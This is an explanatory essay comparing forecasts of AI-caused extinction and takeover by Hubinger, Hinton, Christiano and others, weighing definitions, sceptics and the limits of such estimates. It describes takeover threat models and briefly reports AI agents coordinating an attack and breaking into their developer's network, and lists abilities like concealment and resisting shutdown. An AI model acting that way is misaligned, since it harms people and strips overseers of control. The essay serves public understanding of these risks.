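In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that works on giving AI the right goals, backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction in the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people.

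Hinton then told the BBC that a 10% risk within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). He was accepting someone else's figure as reasonable, which is weaker than giving his own. In December 2024 he had put the risk of extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20% (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026). A 10% risk in every decade would be about 27% over thirty years, so he has either become more worried or expects most of the danger early.

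The most detailed statements came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and later led safety work at the US government's AI institute. He joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He said the numbers express his beliefs and did not come from a model.

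On 9 November he gave the first of three lectures in Toronto, which is printed in full in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that trying to stop them would be as hopeless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He again said that he had no quantitative model or comparable past cases to base a figure on.

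| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September | Extinction | None stated | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Hinton, September | Extinction | None stated | 10 years | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Everything considered | 1 year; 3 years | 4%; 15% |
| Christiano, 9 November | AI takeover | AI built as fast as possible | Not specified | About 50% |
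| Christiano, mid-November | AI able to overthrow a government | No slowdown | 1 year | 1 in 3 |

Christiano's figures of 15% and, two months later, 50% rest on different assumptions, so the second is not an increase in his estimate. For the first, he expected companies and governments to do something about the danger, and for the second, he assumed that they wouldn't. Suppose both figures covered the same three years, and the risk was 50% on the fastest path and 5% on a slower one. An overall risk of 15% would then imply that he gave the fastest path a chance of about 22%.

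The last row comes from an interview published a week after the lecture (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) and concerns a system's ability to overthrow a government, which it might never try to do. The chance of an actual overthrow is the one in three multiplied by the chance that people would use or connect such a system in a way that let it act, and by the chance that it would try.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as having long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. His warning therefore seems to carry more weight than one from someone who has always predicted disaster. But he already saw a serious risk, and his view has changed most on timing. Fortune (2023) quotes him as giving a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die, and perhaps an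 even chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level.

### Extinction, disempowerment and general AI

Press reports often treat extinction, disempowerment and the arrival of AGI as one prediction. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of MIRI as saying that the median view in the AI Impacts survey was a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, so nobody knows how much of that 10% was for extinction. A respondent who expected machines to rule people but keep them well, as Samuel Butler imagined, could have answered 10% while thinking that hardly anyone would die.

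Christiano's estimates vary widely depending on the outcome. In April 2023 he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance of most people dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance of humanity having irreversibly spoiled its future in some way within those ten years. A reporter could have cited any of the three as his estimate of doom.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several well-known estimates of "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The lowest, from Hinton and Amodei, start at 10%, and the highest, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, is 99.99%. Amodei's range of 10 to 25% is for a catastrophic outcome, and Axios notes that some people mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Because the estimates cover different outcomes, an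 average of them would not be meaningful.

The term "loss of control" is also unclear by itself. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) proposes a scale of severity and persistence, on which the attack on Hugging Face would belong near the bottom and the takeover Christiano describes at the top. A forecast that doesn't specify how severe or persistent the loss of control will be could already count as correct.

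### Sceptics and the International AI Safety Report

Axios reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls any figure for the probability of an AI catastrophe a wild guess but thinks one is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". TVW quotes him as saying that the greatest danger is a few companies controlling AI, because AI will come to filter nearly everything people read and hear. In this forecast, people would also lose influence, but to the companies that control AI rather than to AI itself.

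Optimists quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* point out that earlier predictions of disaster, from overpopulation to the Y2K computer bug, mostly failed because people dealt with the problems as they appeared. This record gives a rough base rate, but a biased one, because nobody would be here to count a prediction of extinction that had come true. The optimists add that even very capable AI would need people to build and control things in the physical world. That describes the present well, but it gives less protection once machines do most of the physical work or can pay people to do it.

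The closest thing to an official judgement is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts advised on. It concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control, but not at a level that would let them do so. It gave no probability and, according to The Korea Times, called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". Axios lists what the systems still lacked, including much better long-term planning, concealment and resistance to being shut down.

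The report came out in February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. Its experts had not yet seen hundreds of agents coordinate an attack over several days or get into their own developer's network. Those agents showed more of the missing abilities than tests alone would have suggested. But they lost everything once people intervened, so the report's main conclusion held through the summer. Even so, an assessment written before July 2026 is weak evidence about later models.

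### How much the numbers can bear

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate how likely a driver is to crash because it has records of millions of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid, even though none has ended a civilisation, because they know how asteroids move. There are no past AI takeovers to count and no known laws that predict one, so estimates rest on personal judgement. Christiano and Hinton say much the same about their own figures.

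Waiting will not quickly show which forecasters to trust, either. Suppose we find two forecasters equally credible, and one gives a 15% chance of a takeover within three years while the other gives 1%. If three years pass without a takeover, an outcome the first thought 85% likely and the second 99%, our weight on the first should fall only from 50% to 0.85/(0.85 + 0.99), or 46%. If a takeover did happen, the evidence would come too late to be useful.

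Forecasts by the people with the best information are also the hardest to check. Christiano complained in Toronto that the companies hold the key evidence. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports his account that three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic studying private data on how fast AI was speeding up research, and reached a conclusion similar to his but could not publish the results. Infobae also relays a remark from the technology site Gizmodo that urgency helps some safety organisations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that motive. Companies may also gain from alarming statements if these make their products sound powerful or lead to rules that keep out smaller rivals. Coxon, by contrast, gave up his job to make his forecast. Motives like these are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't make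 a forecast false.

A rough estimate is enough for some decisions. A company should monitor its agents during hacking tests whether the risk is 1% or 10%, because monitoring is cheap and useful in any case. Stopping AI development for ten years would be extremely expensive, so that decision could depend on whether one accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% or Hubinger's 10%. No survey or tournament has reduced this 26-fold difference.

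A forecast about AI can also change what it predicts. The Y2K bug did little damage, but the warnings had led governments and companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars fixing their software. Countries that had spent much less also had few problems, so people still argue about how much of that money was necessary. A warning about AI could likewise prevent what it describes, and afterwards look exaggerated. It could also make it more likely, if a government hears how powerful AI will soon be and decides that it must build it first. Christiano's 15% already includes a guess about how people will respond. It will have been too high if enough of them slow down because of it, and may have been too low if they decide that an 85% chance of safety is good enough.
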